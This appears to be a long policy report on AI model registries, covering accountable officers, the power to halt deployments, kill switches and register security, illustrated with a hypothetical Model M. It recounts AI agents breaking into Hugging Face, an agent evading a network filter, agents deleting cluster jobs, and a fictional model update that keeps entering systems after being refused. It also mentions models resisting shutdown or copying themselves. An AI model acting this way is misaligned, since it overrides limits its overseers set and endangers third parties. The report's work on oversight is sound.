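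| Anthropic's policy | Responsible Scaling Officer | Accountable officer, jointly with the chief executive | Company policy |

### Anthropic's officer and a rival design

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is the closest of these to an accountable officer. Under the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company's rules for managing catastrophic risk, the officer approves relevant decisions to develop or deploy models and reviews major contracts. The officer also oversees how the company carries out the policy, including whether the work has enough resources, and handles reports of noncompliance. In addition, the officer proposes changes to the policy and decides how to interpret it.

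The officer and the chief executive together approve each Risk Report, Anthropic's regular public analysis of the dangers of its models, and make "the ultimate determination" about the development or deployment plans that follow from it. They then send the decision to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds little to the risk from other companies' models, the board and the trust must also approve the report.

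Under the policy, staff can take any report to at least one executive who doesn't work under the officer. If the report concerns the officer's conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member.

These powers are substantial, but they come from a policy that Anthropic's board can change. The policy's governance section doesn't cover disagreements between the chief executive and the officer, and it gives the officer no special protection from dismissal. Joint approval implies that either of them can block a plan, but if the chief executive can replace the officer, a refusal may be overcome by appointing someone who will approve the plan.

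*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) would divide the work differently, using methods adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. Each risk has an owner, a senior manager who decides what to do about it. A chief risk officer runs the process, advises the owners and challenges their decisions, but must not be an owner. Campos and colleagues argue that without this challenge, deadlines and performance targets are likely to take priority over safety. A board committee oversees senior management, and internal auditors report directly to the board so that managers can't suppress the auditors' findings.

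On this view, an officer who approves releases is compromised, because the officer must later question those same approvals. Company A could avoid this problem by having its product executives decide to release Model M and answer for that choice. The officer could object and, if necessary, stop the release, but could never order one and would get no credit if it succeeded.

### Banks, personal data and dangerous pathogens

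Governments have long required companies in other fields to name accountable individuals. In British finance, regulators hold senior managers personally answerable for their own areas. *AI Governance Is Becoming a Named Accountability* (Noon, 2026) reports that the regulators asked whether AI needed a separate responsible manager, and that most of the feedback was against it. The regulators then confirmed that whoever already runs an area answers for the AI in it, so the manager in charge of retail lending answers for software that helps decide on loans. That manager must be able to show that they took reasonable steps to oversee the software, and regulators can investigate and punish a manager who can't.

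Noon, who advises boards on AI, notes that nobody updated a job description or signed a new appointment letter when this happened. A manager could therefore be accountable for an AI system without realising it. A registry can prevent this by requiring the officer to sign an acceptance of the role.

British regulators have already punished a technology executive under this regime. In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many of them couldn't get into their accounts. The Prudential Regulation Authority fined the bank's former chief information officer £81,620 in 2023 for not taking reasonable steps to make sure TSB managed a key supplier properly. Regulators had already fined TSB £48.65 million.

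One fine shows that the duty can be enforced, but it is not evidence that banks are safer, and Noon gives no figures on safety. When the Prudential Regulation Authority reviewed the regime in 2020, most of the firms it surveyed said that behaviour had improved. This is weak evidence because firms have an obvious reason to give their regulator a favourable answer.

European data protection law is a better guide to protecting the officer. It requires many organisations that handle personal data on a large scale to appoint a data protection officer. The employer must provide enough resources, and may not tell the officer how to do the job or dismiss them for doing it. The officer reports directly to the highest level of management, and can hold a second post only if the two don't conflict. But data protection officers advise and monitor, and can't order a company to stop. When European authorities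 surveyed these officers in 2023, they still found some without enough resources and others with conflicting duties.

American laboratories that work with the most dangerous pathogens must name a responsible official, whom the government vets. This official must have the authority to act for the laboratory and be physically present there, because a leak can't be handled by telephone alone. The laboratory can appoint alternates to cover absences.

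The limits of that system became clear in 2014, more than a decade after the requirement for a responsible official was introduced, when workers clearing a storage room on the National Institutes of Health campus found forgotten vials of smallpox virus from the 1950s. An official can't look after material that nobody has listed, so Company A's officer will depend on the scans to find stray copies of Model M.

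### Rank, independence and resources

The officer must be senior enough to give orders to the heads of research, product and security. SB 1047 required a signature from the chief technology officer or someone more senior. That makes sense for certification, because an executive at that level knows the facts and can't easily claim later to have been misinformed. But a chief technology officer usually oversees the building of the models, and both the EU Code and Campos and colleagues would keep that person out of the monitoring role. Company A can have its chief technology officer sign the filings and make its chief risk officer the accountable officer.

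The officer can report to the chief executive from day to day, but also needs a direct line to the board in case the chief executive is the problem. Companies that signed the White House accord have promised to create an independent board committee, which could receive the officer's reports at no extra cost. A direct line is also useful because, according to Campos and colleagues, people at each level of management have an incentive to pass on good news, so senior leaders may hear only a small part of what they need to know.

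The officer's independence also depends on pay. If half of the officer's bonus depends on Model M's sales, each week of delay costs the officer money. Company A should therefore not tie the bonus to release dates or revenue. The officer will probably still own shares in the company, as many senior technology employees do, and so will not be fully independent. The EU Code lists suitable incentives and "sufficient independence" among the signs of a healthy risk culture.

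The Code also lists the resources that people in these roles need: staff, money, information and computing power. Computing power is easy to overlook. Suppose the officer doubts a test of whether Model M can help make biological weapons. Without a budget for computing power, the officer would have to ask the product team to interrupt its own work and repeat the test on its machines. SB 1047's audit of "empowerment" would have been a good way to discover this kind of dependence.

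### Dismissal and government approval

An officer who expects to be dismissed for saying no will do so less often. The EU Code's measures against retaliation protect people who give the authorities information about systemic risks, if they reasonably believe the information is true. An officer who has only argued with the chief executive may not be covered. The European rule for data protection officers is closer to what Company A needs, because it protects them from retaliation for doing their ordinary work.

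Companies should be able to dismiss an accountable officer, since some officers will be incompetent or dishonest. Company A could give the independent board committee the power to dismiss the officer and require it to record its reasons. The company should also tell the registry office within two working days when an officer leaves, and the departing officer should be free to give the office a separate explanation. Officials would then notice if three officers left a company in one year.

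British financial regulators approve senior managers before they start, and the American government vets the officials responsible for pathogens. An AI registry office shouldn't have that power, because it could reject Company A's candidate, leaving Model M's entry incomplete and keeping the model off the market. That would turn registration into licensing. The office can check that the person exists, has accepted the post and meets any plain conditions in the law, such as not running product development.

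### One officer, with deputies

A company with five registered models could name one officer for all of them or a separate officer for each. Separate officers would know their models in more detail, but the person who knows a model best is probably the manager in charge of building it, who has the strongest reason to want it released. Separate officers would also struggle with dangers that the models share, such as a weakness in the storage system that holds all of their weights.

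A single officer for the whole company, supported by a technical lead for each model, is the better choice. The EU Code allows a similar arrangement, in which executives assign lower-level responsibilities to the managers of particular products. The officer's name should still appear in every model's entry, so that an official handling an incident report about that model doesn't have to look for it elsewhere.

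One person can't always be available. An officer who works 45 hours a week for 46 weeks is on duty for 2,070 hours a year, or about 24% of the time. A deadline for reporting an incident could pass while the officer is on holiday. Under the EU Code, a company has two days to make an initial report after learning that its model seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights.

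New York's idea of three contacts is worth keeping, but two of the three should be deputies with the officer's full powers, so that they can act without waking the officer for permission. Neither deputy should work on product development, and at least one should live in a different time zone from the officer.

### Blame and personal liability

The main objection to naming one person is that the company will find it convenient to blame that person for everything. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls somebody in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human may absorb the blame, protecting the system and its maker, even if that human had little control over what happened.

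Suppose the officer at Company A asks for twelve more security staff, the chief executive refuses, and somebody steals Model M six months later. The chief executive then tells the newspapers that the officer, whose name is on the register, was responsible for security.

The best protection is to limit the officer's liability to what the officer had the power to do. If the entry lists those powers, an investigator can see that they didn't include the security budget. Company A should also keep a dated record of the officer's requests and the replies. Noon observes that regulators and courts first ask who raised a risk, who had oversight and who signed off. In this case the answers would point them to the chief executive.

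The company must remain liable as well, as TSB did. New York's penalties for a missing or false disclosure statement apply to the developer, and that section of the law creates no separate penalty for the contacts. SB 1047 would have cancelled contract terms that made customers take on a developer's liability in exchange for access to its products. A registry law could likewise cancel terms in employment contracts that make an officer pay the company's fines.

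These protections are weaker when nobody can reconstruct what happened. When one of Anthropic's AI agents deleted jobs on a sensitive cluster, the company had no log of the agent's reasons. An officer in that position might be blamed simply for being the only human with a relevant title. It would be fairer to ask whether the officer knew the logs were missing and had the power to require them.

Liability could also deter good candidates, who would reasonably fear answering for a technology that its own builders can't fully explain. A company might then have to choose from people who understate the risks or don't understand them well enough to be worried.

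An officer with real power over a frontier model should be personally liable for ignoring a clear warning, just as a senior manager at a British bank would be. Data protection officers generally aren't personally liable for their employers' breaches, but that exemption suits an advisory role. The "reasonable steps" standard is a sensible compromise because it judges what the officer did rather than assuming that every disaster was the officer's fault. A description of the checks behind each signature, of the kind SB 1047 would have required, would give a careful officer evidence to rely on later.

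Criminal penalties need more caution. Perjury normally requires a deliberate lie, so an honest signer should be safe from the penalty in California's earlier draft. But a candidate might still worry that a prosecutor would judge a disputed safety assessment to be dishonest. Civil fines for serious carelessness, with criminal penalties only for deliberate falsehood, would probably deter fewer candidates. Company A should pay for the officer's legal defence and insurance, but not for any personal fine, because the fine would then have no effect on the officer.

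### Model M's officer

Company A appoints its chief risk officer as its accountable officer. Before filing, it asks her to sign an acceptance that lists her powers, so she can refuse the post if they are too limited. Her name and job title go in the registry entry. The registry should not publish her telephone number, just as New York leaves contact details out of its public list of developers.

| Field | Entry | Update when |
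|---|---|---|
| Accountable officer | Chief risk officer: name, 24-hour telephone number, signed acceptance and list of powers; two deputies with the same powers; direct line to the independent board committee; no role in product development | Within two working days of any change of officer, deputy or powers; confirm twice a year |
| Certifying executive | Chief technology officer, with a description of the checks behind each signed statement | New statement or new signer |
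| Halt authority | | |

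## Giving the officer power to halt a deployment

The last blank field in Model M's entry is halt authority. Company A's chief risk officer has agreed to be the accountable officer, but she doesn't yet have the power to halt a deployment.

### Who has proposed such an officer

In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) propose an independent team inside each frontier laboratory, with an employee's access and the power to halt a training run above a stated amount of compute, the release of a model above a stated level of capability, or the use of AI agents outside a sandbox (an isolated test environment). They write that a person "holds the stop and does not report to the chief executive". A pooled industry fund would pay the team, so no laboratory could cut off its team's salaries.

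This person is an outsider, so a laboratory would have to grant the power by contract. Rosenbacke and colleagues expect that a law will eventually have to back it. For now they ask laboratories only to publish a "governance map" showing who holds each power, who can override it and who must be told about an override. The map would fit easily into a registry entry, but they propose that laboratories publish it themselves. Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions of this kind.

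*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) considers a single national project to build very advanced AI. Any member of the technical staff could request a pause, and a named contact would carry it out as the "sole intermediary required to execute a pause instruction". Longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer approves relevant deployment decisions and can refuse a release, but this power does not necessarily include withdrawing a model that customers already use.

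Two federal proposals come close to combining a register with a named person. The *FRONTIER Act*, a U.S. House bill from July 2026, would create a national register with nearly the same contents as New York's, including three contacts. It would give the power to suspend models to the Secretary of Commerce. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would make each developer name an officer responsible for its safety framework. Developers would file their frameworks, including the conditions for stopping, in a public catalogue. The officer would maintain and implement the framework, but the government would hold the emergency power to halt a model.

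None of these proposals makes a company officer's halt power part of a registration.

### What she may stop, on what evidence and for how long

The officer needs authority over internal use and training as well as releases. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were running in internal tests, so a power limited to releases would not have covered them.

The evidence she needs should depend on how long the halt will last. Suppose Model M earns $12 million a day and she fears an accident that would cause $1 billion in damage, roughly where the FRONTIER Act begins to call a risk catastrophic. A 12-hour halt costs $6 million in revenue. If it would prevent the accident, it is worth ordering when the chance of the accident is above

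$6 million ÷ $1 billion = 0.6%.

A 30-day halt costs $360 million, so the chance would have to be above 36%. These figures leave out customers' losses, which would raise both percentages, and any deaths, which would lower them. But they show why a reasonable suspicion can justify a halt of a few hours, while a month's halt needs evidence that persuades other people.

| Question | Rule for Model M |
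|---|---|
| What may she stop? | A release, all or part of the service, internal use, a training run, or any transfer or publication of the weights |
| On what evidence? | At first, a reasonable belief that continuing could cause serious harm, or a trigger agreed in advance; after 72 hours, written evidence that the danger remains |
| For how long? | 72 hours on her own authority; then up to 30 days at a time with the independent board committee's agreement |
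| Who can overrule her? | Only that committee, with written reasons, within 24 hours of a request from the chief executive |
| Who must hear of it? | The chief executive and the committee at once; affected customers as soon as possible; the registry office within 24 hours |

The 72-hour limit comes from ARI's plan for government emergency orders. The halt should stay in force until the committee decides, even if the committee misses its deadline. Otherwise, directors who wanted Model M back on sale could end the halt by not meeting.

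Agreed triggers might include a confirmed theft of weights or a model disabling its own monitoring. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare such triggers to stock exchange rules that halt trading when prices move past a fixed level, so that nobody has to choose the level during a panic. But a list of triggers will miss some dangers. *Deployment Corrections* (2023), which sets out how developers could withdraw or restrict a model after release, recommends that people also be able to act when no threshold has been met. It adds that companies need a chain of command for when their leaders are unavailable. At Company A, the two deputies take charge at those times, and any engineer on the monitoring team can stop part of the service for one hour while a deputy decides.

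Restarting a deployment should take more work than halting it. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* would require a safety case, a written argument, supported by evidence, that resuming is safe. At Company A, the engineers who fixed the problem would write the safety case, and someone outside their team would review it.

The officer should also record her reasons when she receives a serious warning and decides not to act. Rosenbacke and colleagues point to the Swiss financial regulator, which worried about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest, before the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

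### Whether the switch works

An officer's order to halt a deployment works only if the developer has the technical means to carry it out. California's SB 53, which now governs frontier developers, does not require them to keep the ability to shut a model down, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The vetoed SB 1047 would have required it.

A model that runs in a data centre is the easiest to stop. NEPIC's *Kill switches in artificial intelligence* explains that the operator can disconnect users or, in an extreme case, close the data centre. A copy on a customer's own machine is harder to stop, because the command has to reach the machine, which the customer may have altered to ignore it.

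Company A also needs switches that turn off only part of the service. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from its two newest models. Anthropic couldn't check the nationality of so many users, so the order effectively shut the models down worldwide, according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026).

The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, lists useful measures short of a full shutdown. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* reports that developers would have to be able to refuse new requests, restrict users, block suspicious accounts, reduce computing power and disable single capabilities, as well as shut down the whole model. Some such tools are already on sale. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes one from Salesforce's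 MuleSoft that can halt a single request, session or agent, or a company's entire account. It blocks the passwords and keys that an agent needs. The seller claims that the order holds even if the agent tries to evade it.

Model M's custody record shows how much control the officer has over each copy. Of the 13 copies, she can have the three on Company A's storage locked. Nine are with the cloud provider, whose help she may need if an intruder has taken over Company A's account. One is with a partner, whose staff have to act for her. She has no control over copies that have been stolen or published.

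California officials have recommended that developers and their cloud providers plan together for halting a deployment. Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* reports that the joint plans would cover stopping training, disabling agents and restricting access. Independent specialists would test the plans regularly and check whether a model could resist shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers. The officials concede that it is hard to disable models already running on independent outside servers. A 2024 proposal from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, calls for AI chips that run only with valid authorisation, which might make it possible to disable some of those copies. But these chips would have to be different from the ones now in data centres.

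Rosenbacke and colleagues call a power to halt a deployment that nobody has used or tested "a claim, not a fact". Company A should therefore rehearse a halt twice a year on a small share of its traffic and record how long each step takes.

### Medicine, oil rigs and OpenAI's safety committee

The European Union's rules for medicines are the closest precedent for giving a named person this power. Every manufacturer must have a Qualified Person, a specialist with prescribed training who certifies that each batch was made and tested as the law and the product's authorisation require. A batch can't go on sale without this certification. The manufacturer names the Qualified Person to the authorities and must tell them immediately if it has to replace that person unexpectedly.

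The Qualified Person can therefore stop a batch by doing nothing, while Company A's officer has to interrupt a launch already under way. Company A can borrow part of the European rule by making each release wait until the officer has recorded that she has seen the final test results and is not halting it. Its product executives would still decide whether to release a model. The comparison is limited because a Qualified Person checks each batch against an agreed specification, and there is none for a safe frontier model. The medicines system is also a licensing system, which a register need not be.

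Many dangerous industries give every worker the authority to stop a job. The Deepwater Horizon oil rig had such a policy in April 2010, when the crew tested whether the well was sealed. The test showed pressure where there should have been none, but the crew accepted a mistaken explanation and carried on. The well blew out that night and killed 11 people. During the emergency, it was unclear whether the captain or the drilling manager was in command. A crew member pressed the button to disconnect the rig from the well, but the rig didn't disconnect.

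The disaster shows three weaknesses that Company A has to avoid. If everyone has the right to call a halt, nobody may use it when colleagues have a comforting explanation, which is a reason to name one person and agree on triggers in advance. The company also has to make the chain of command clear before an emergency and have someone test the switch.

OpenAI already has a body that can stop a release. When the company restructured in October 2025, it agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that the safety committee of its controlling non-profit can require safety measures, up to halting a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release. The committee's chair may not sit on the board of the for-profit company. This is stronger than an ordinary company policy because OpenAI made the commitment to outside officials. But a committee is better suited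 to launches, which companies plan weeks ahead, than to urgent decisions outside working hours.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI halted several kinds of work in 2026, and its reactions became faster. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that engineers noticed some of its agents' unauthorised network traffic in May but didn't understand its wider significance until an audit in July. The attack on Hugging Face took place from 11 to 13 July, and on 20 July OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely attackers. On 18 August it disclosed a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for deployment. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

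On 20 September an agent in another training run got around a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run. By 25 September it had said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it was confident in additional safeguards. Three days later the Wall Street Journal reported that the company was shelving the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because in internal tests the model didn't reliably stay within the limits of its authority.

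Anthropic said on 31 August that it had also halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

These pauses show that companies will sometimes give up time and revenue for safety, but they are weaker evidence that a company would do so without outside pressure. OpenAI's attack had a public victim, and Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, according to Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra was also easier than withdrawing a model in use, because no outside customer yet depended on it.

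Public accounts generally credit these decisions to OpenAI without making clear which executive or committee made them. They also differ about the cause of the September pause. The Press Trust of India, following OpenAI's report, traced it to the agent that contacted the chatbot, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. A halt notice with a date, a reason and a name would have settled both questions. OpenAI also decides for itself when its safeguards are good enough to resume.

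### Would she use it, and should she?

Critics of in-house safety staff doubt that an employee can stop her employer. Sofi (2026), in *The World Has Arms Control Regimes*, writes of the weapons experts whom AI companies hire: "They can be overruled by commercial considerations. They can be let go." Company A's officer has some protection, because the board committee controls her dismissal and her halt stands while the chief executive appeals. But Rosenbacke and colleagues judge independence by who can fire the person and who pays the pension, and in her case Company A still does both.

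An outsider with the same power would be more independent but would still rely on the company for access and for help interpreting the logs. The outsider would also need a kind of contract that, as far as Rosenbacke and colleagues know, no laboratory has signed. Company A can appoint its own officer now and add an outsider later.

Competition is a harder problem because it also affects the board committee. In December 2025 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared the safety policies of 12 companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Nine set conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development. Six, including Anthropic, did both. Two months later Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if it couldn't show adequate safeguards, arguing that one company stopping achieves little when rivals continue.

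That reasoning is much weaker against a 72-hour halt, which gives a rival only three days, than against a halt of several months, when Company A could lose customers for good. The officer's power is therefore most credible for short emergencies. Long pauses probably need rules that also bind Company A's competitors.

Many of her halts will prove unnecessary. If she stops the service each time the chance of a $1 billion accident is 1%, she is right to do so by the calculation above, but in about 99 cases out of 100 the accident wouldn't have happened anyway. After five such halts, her colleagues may stop taking her seriously. She can reduce the disruption by choosing the smallest measure that deals with the danger, such as blocking one account. Company A can review each halt to improve its triggers. It shouldn't judge her by the number of halts because, as Rosenbacke and colleagues observe,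 frequent stops can mean either a vigilant supervisor or poor controls earlier in the process.

A needless halt can also do harm. Suppose a hospital uses Model M to sort urgent messages from patients. If Company A halts the model without warning, a patient may wait too long for a reply. The AI Kill Switch Act could require developers to move dependent services to a backup or an earlier version of the model, which is a good rule for Company A to adopt voluntarily. Company A should also tell customers in advance which functions it might switch off, so they can plan.

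The switch is a security risk. CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes* argues that compulsory kill switches would endanger critical infrastructure. An intruder who stole the officer's password might, for instance, shut down every service that depends on Model M. At Company A, the officer should therefore give the order, and a second employee should confirm her identity and carry it out. The shutdown tool should be able to stop the model but not copy or restart it.

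The officer can interrupt a service that millions of people use on her own judgement. Rocket launches have a similar rule. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that controllers ask every station in turn, and a single "no-go" holds the launch. The risk of a mistaken halt is limited because the officer can only stop a deployment, and other people can reverse her decision within a day. Leaving a dangerous model running may be an irreversible mistake, so the deputies and the monitoring team can also start a halt, and serious warnings should go to the board committee as well as to her.

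An officer who fears personal liability might also halt any deployment that looks doubtful, just as a surgeon can keep a low death rate by refusing the sickest patients. The "reasonable steps" standard would reduce that temptation.

### Orders from outside the company

An officer can't help if the company ignores her or if she makes the wrong decision. Most recent government proposals are meant for those cases, but they differ on whether an official should be able to stop a model and who should review the order.

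In June 2026 OpenAI proposed that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluate frontier models before release. Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that under this proposal CAISI couldn't block a release, and a developer could release a model anyway if CAISI missed its deadline. Eight days after OpenAI's proposal, Anthropic proposed testing modelled on US aircraft regulation. Under that proposal, the government could block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed.

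| Plan | Who could stop a model | Limits on the power | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Not the government evaluator | Not applicable | Company proposal |
| Anthropic | The government | Model must fail its tests | Company proposal |
| ARI | Senior federal officials in named offices | Lapses after 72 hours unless they ask a court to extend it | Advocacy group's proposal |
| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of Commerce | 45 days at first, then 90; hearing and court review | Bill, July 2026 |
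| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | Measures in proportion to the danger | Bill, July 2026 |
| California | State officials | Least restrictive measure; court review; ends when the danger passes | Recommendation, November 2026 |
| New York | Not decided | Not decided | Under consideration |

ARI's plan sets the strictest time limit for officials. An order would take effect immediately, but a court could uphold it only on substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. The FRONTIER Act gives the Secretary longer. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the developer could demand a fast hearing where the Secretary would have to justify the order. The bill would also stop states from imposing new duties on several of the same subjects, and its supporters name New York's RAISE Act as one of the laws they have in mind.

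Under the AI Kill Switch Act, officials could issue an emergency order if, for example, a model sabotaged a shutdown instruction or its unintended conduct caused at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage. The company would carry out the order itself, and Homeland Security would have no direct access to its servers. Fines for disobeying an emergency order could reach $20 million a day, according to Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026). In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators had discussed a separate draft that would let Washington block unsafe models and would override state AI laws.

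New York's plans are less developed. Governor Hochul said in September that the state was considering adding emergency shutdown mechanisms to the RAISE Act, Infobae reported. On 18 November, California's governor published detailed recommendations that would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to Random Length News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* explains that the power would apply when a company refuses to contain a dangerous system. Gillian Hadfield, who has argued for suspending registrations when serious risks appear, was one of the four outside experts who advised on the recommendations. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* notes that they have no legal force until the legislature acts.

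Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, told Reason that government was "very unlikely" to be able to use such a law quickly enough. He also fears that companies would meet the official standard and then stop trying to do better. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Frazier and Lisa Klaassen (2026) complain that lawmakers haven't made clear who would give the order, what it would shut off or when it would be justified.

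Thierer's point about speed supports letting the officer decide first whether to halt a deployment, because she has the logs and the engineers. It doesn't help when a company won't act. ARI's plan is the most sensible for that case, since it lets officials respond at once but requires them to justify their action to a court within days. California's rule of using the least restrictive measure would be a good addition. If OpenAI's plan became law instead, the officer would matter more, because only the company could stop a model that had failed its government evaluation.

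Even if a separate statute grants this power, the register would help officials use it well. If the register shows that Company A's officer halted Model M and the board overruled her, officials have a strong reason to look more closely.

### One halt of Model M, hour by hour

Suppose Company A sells Model M. On Thursday it released version 2 to customers, an update meant to improve the model on long tasks. Early on Sunday, a security firm calls the 24-hour number.

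| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Sunday 01:00 | The firm reports that AI agents have used a stolen password to enter a water company's control system. The traffic comes from Company A's service. The officer is asleep, so a deputy in another time zone answers. |
| 01:25 | The on-call engineer matches the traffic to 40 agents on one customer's account and blocks the account. The deputy confirms the block. |
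| 02:10 | A search finds the same behaviour in two unrelated accounts. The deputy now suspects the model and not the customer. |
| 02:20 | The deputy orders a halt to tool use, the model's ability to operate other software, for every customer. Model M can still answer questions. The deputy tells the chief executive and the board committee. |
| 02:40 | The service's agents have all stopped. Company A moves hospitals and other critical users to an older model. |
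| 03:00 | The deputy also halts Company A's own agents, and a training run that uses Model M to grade answers. |
| 03:10 | The deputy calls the partner that holds a copy. Its night staff have no authority to turn it off. |
| 03:30 | The deputy notifies the registry office and reports the danger to the water supply to the public safety authorities. |
| 05:30 | The partner confirms that its copy is off. |
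| 09:00 | The officer has taken over. The chief executive asks the committee to restore tool use, because the largest customer is threatening to leave. |
| 15:00 | The committee meets by video, keeps the halt in force and records its reasons. |
| Monday 10:00 | Engineers find that the training for version 2 rewarded agents for finishing a task even after a system had refused them entry. Version 1 shows no such behaviour in 2,000 test runs. |
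| 18:00 | A reviewer from another team accepts the safety case for version 1. The officer allows tool use to resume on that version only. |
| Wednesday 02:20 | The 72 hours end. The committee has already agreed to keep version 2 off for up to 30 more days. |

If each of the 40 agents tried a new system every ten minutes, together they made 240 attempts an hour. The engineer stopped them 25 minutes after the call, after about 100 more attempts. If Company A had waited for a meeting at 09:00 on Monday, the agents would have made 7,680.

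Tool use was off for almost 40 hours. If it normally brings in 40% of Model M's $12 million in daily revenue, the halt cost about $7.9 million. Moving customers back to version 1 on Monday kept the cost from rising.

The 2,000 clean test runs don't prove that version 1 is safe. If each run had an independent 0.15% chance of failure, there would still be roughly a 5% chance that none of the 2,000 failed. The tests also cover only the situations the engineers thought to try, so the monitoring team should watch version 1 closely for the next few weeks.

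The partner's copy took the longest to turn off, with the shutdown coming two hours and 20 minutes after the deputy's call. Company A should change the contract so that the partner's night staff can act on a deputy's order. Turning off the agents doesn't undo what they have already done. They may have left stolen passwords or harmful code on other companies' machines, and each victim has to search its own systems.

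After the halt, Company A updates the last field in the entry:

| Field | Entry | Update when |
|---|---|---|
| Halt authority | Accountable officer and two deputies; covers release, service, internal use, training and transfers of weights; 72 hours alone, then the board committee; only the committee can overrule; date and result of the last rehearsal or halt; one stored copy that only a partner can turn off | Within 24 hours of a halt or an overruling; after each rehearsal; before any change to the powers |

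## Protecting and enforcing the register

Model M's entry now has an answer in every field. After Company A files it, the registry office has to keep parts of it secret, check it for errors, and deal with developers that file late or lie.

### Who may read each field

New York will publish a list of the developers that have filed, but not their contacts. Model M's entry is much longer than New York's form, and it needs a third level of access because it shows who holds copies of the weights. The public should see enough to identify the model. Registry staff should see what they need for routine checks, and perhaps six officials with security clearance should see the facts most useful to a thief.

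| Field | Public | Registry staff | Cleared group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Names, main address | Registration number, other addresses | |
| Owners and contacts | | All | |
| Model and version | Name, version and status, once released | The same, before release | |
| Size, compute, data amount, design | | All | |
| Hardware | | Total capacity | Name of cloud provider |
| Use and monitoring | Purpose | What triggers a response | |
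| Tests | | List, with references to reports | |
| Security | | | Grade, date, assessor |
| Openness | All | | |
| Provenance statement | Link to public summary | Signer, date, hash of the ledger | Page on dangerous material |
| Chain of custody | | Date and result of last count, hash of the log | Number of copies by location, organisations, chief custodian |
| Accountable officer | Name and job title | Telephone number, deputies, signed acceptance | |
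| Certifying executive | Name and job title | Checks behind each statement | |
| Halt authority | | Powers, rehearsals, past halts | The copy that only a partner can turn off |

Some of these facts are harmful only in combination. A thief gains little from knowing that a partner holds one copy of Model M. But if the register also lists the partner's name, a low security grade and a note that Company A can't turn that copy off, the thief can tell which copy to target first.

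State law doesn't yet protect the last two columns. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1422* exempts incident reports and summaries of internal risk from public records requests, but not disclosure statements. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) doesn't list disclosure statements among its exemptions either. General exemptions, such as those for trade secrets, might cover some fields, but officials would have to argue each case. The gap hardly matters while the form contains only names, addresses and owners. Before the office adds custody or data sources, the legislature should exempt everything outside the public column.

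### The register as a target

A spy who breaks into Company A learns about one company, but the register would have similar facts about all its competitors too.

An intruder who altered the register could do more harm than one who only read it. If the intruder replaced the accountable officer's telephone number, an official calling about stolen model weights might reach an impostor who falsely promises to investigate.

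The cleared column is only a page or two per model, so the office can keep it on a computer with no network connection, or on paper in a safe. Two officials should open it together and record why. Other staff should be able to look up one entry at a time but not download the whole register. Illinois limits access to reports on the internal use of models to officials with "a specific need to know the information", which would be a good rule for these fields too.

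The office should send Company A a signed copy of each filing, so the company can tell if somebody changes the entry. It should also keep the emergency telephone numbers offline, in case an attack shuts down the register. If intruders get in, the office should tell the affected developers within 24 hours, so they can move exposed copies and warn their custodians.

Sharing register entries creates more copies to protect. New York's office may pass incident reports to other government bodies at its discretion. When another body needs information from the cleared column, the office should answer a specific question where possible instead of sending the entry.

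The office has to keep old entries for some time, because a company may discover a theft years later and need to know who held copies when it happened. Illinois makes developers keep their audit reports for as long as a model is deployed plus five years, and the register could use the same period. The office can delete some details sooner, such as a former officer's telephone number, but it should keep the officer's name and dates of service.

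### Checking an entry without seeing the model

An official can check much of Model M's entry with a calculator. The model's 400 billion parameters and 30 trillion tokens imply 7.2 × 10^25 operations for the first training run, the figure Company A declared.

For a sparse model, the official has to use the number of active parameters. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters but uses only 50 billion for each token, and its developer trained it on the same amount of data. Its first run would have taken 9 × 10^24 operations. An official who used the total number of parameters would get 1.8 × 10^26 and wrongly conclude that the model had passed New York's threshold.

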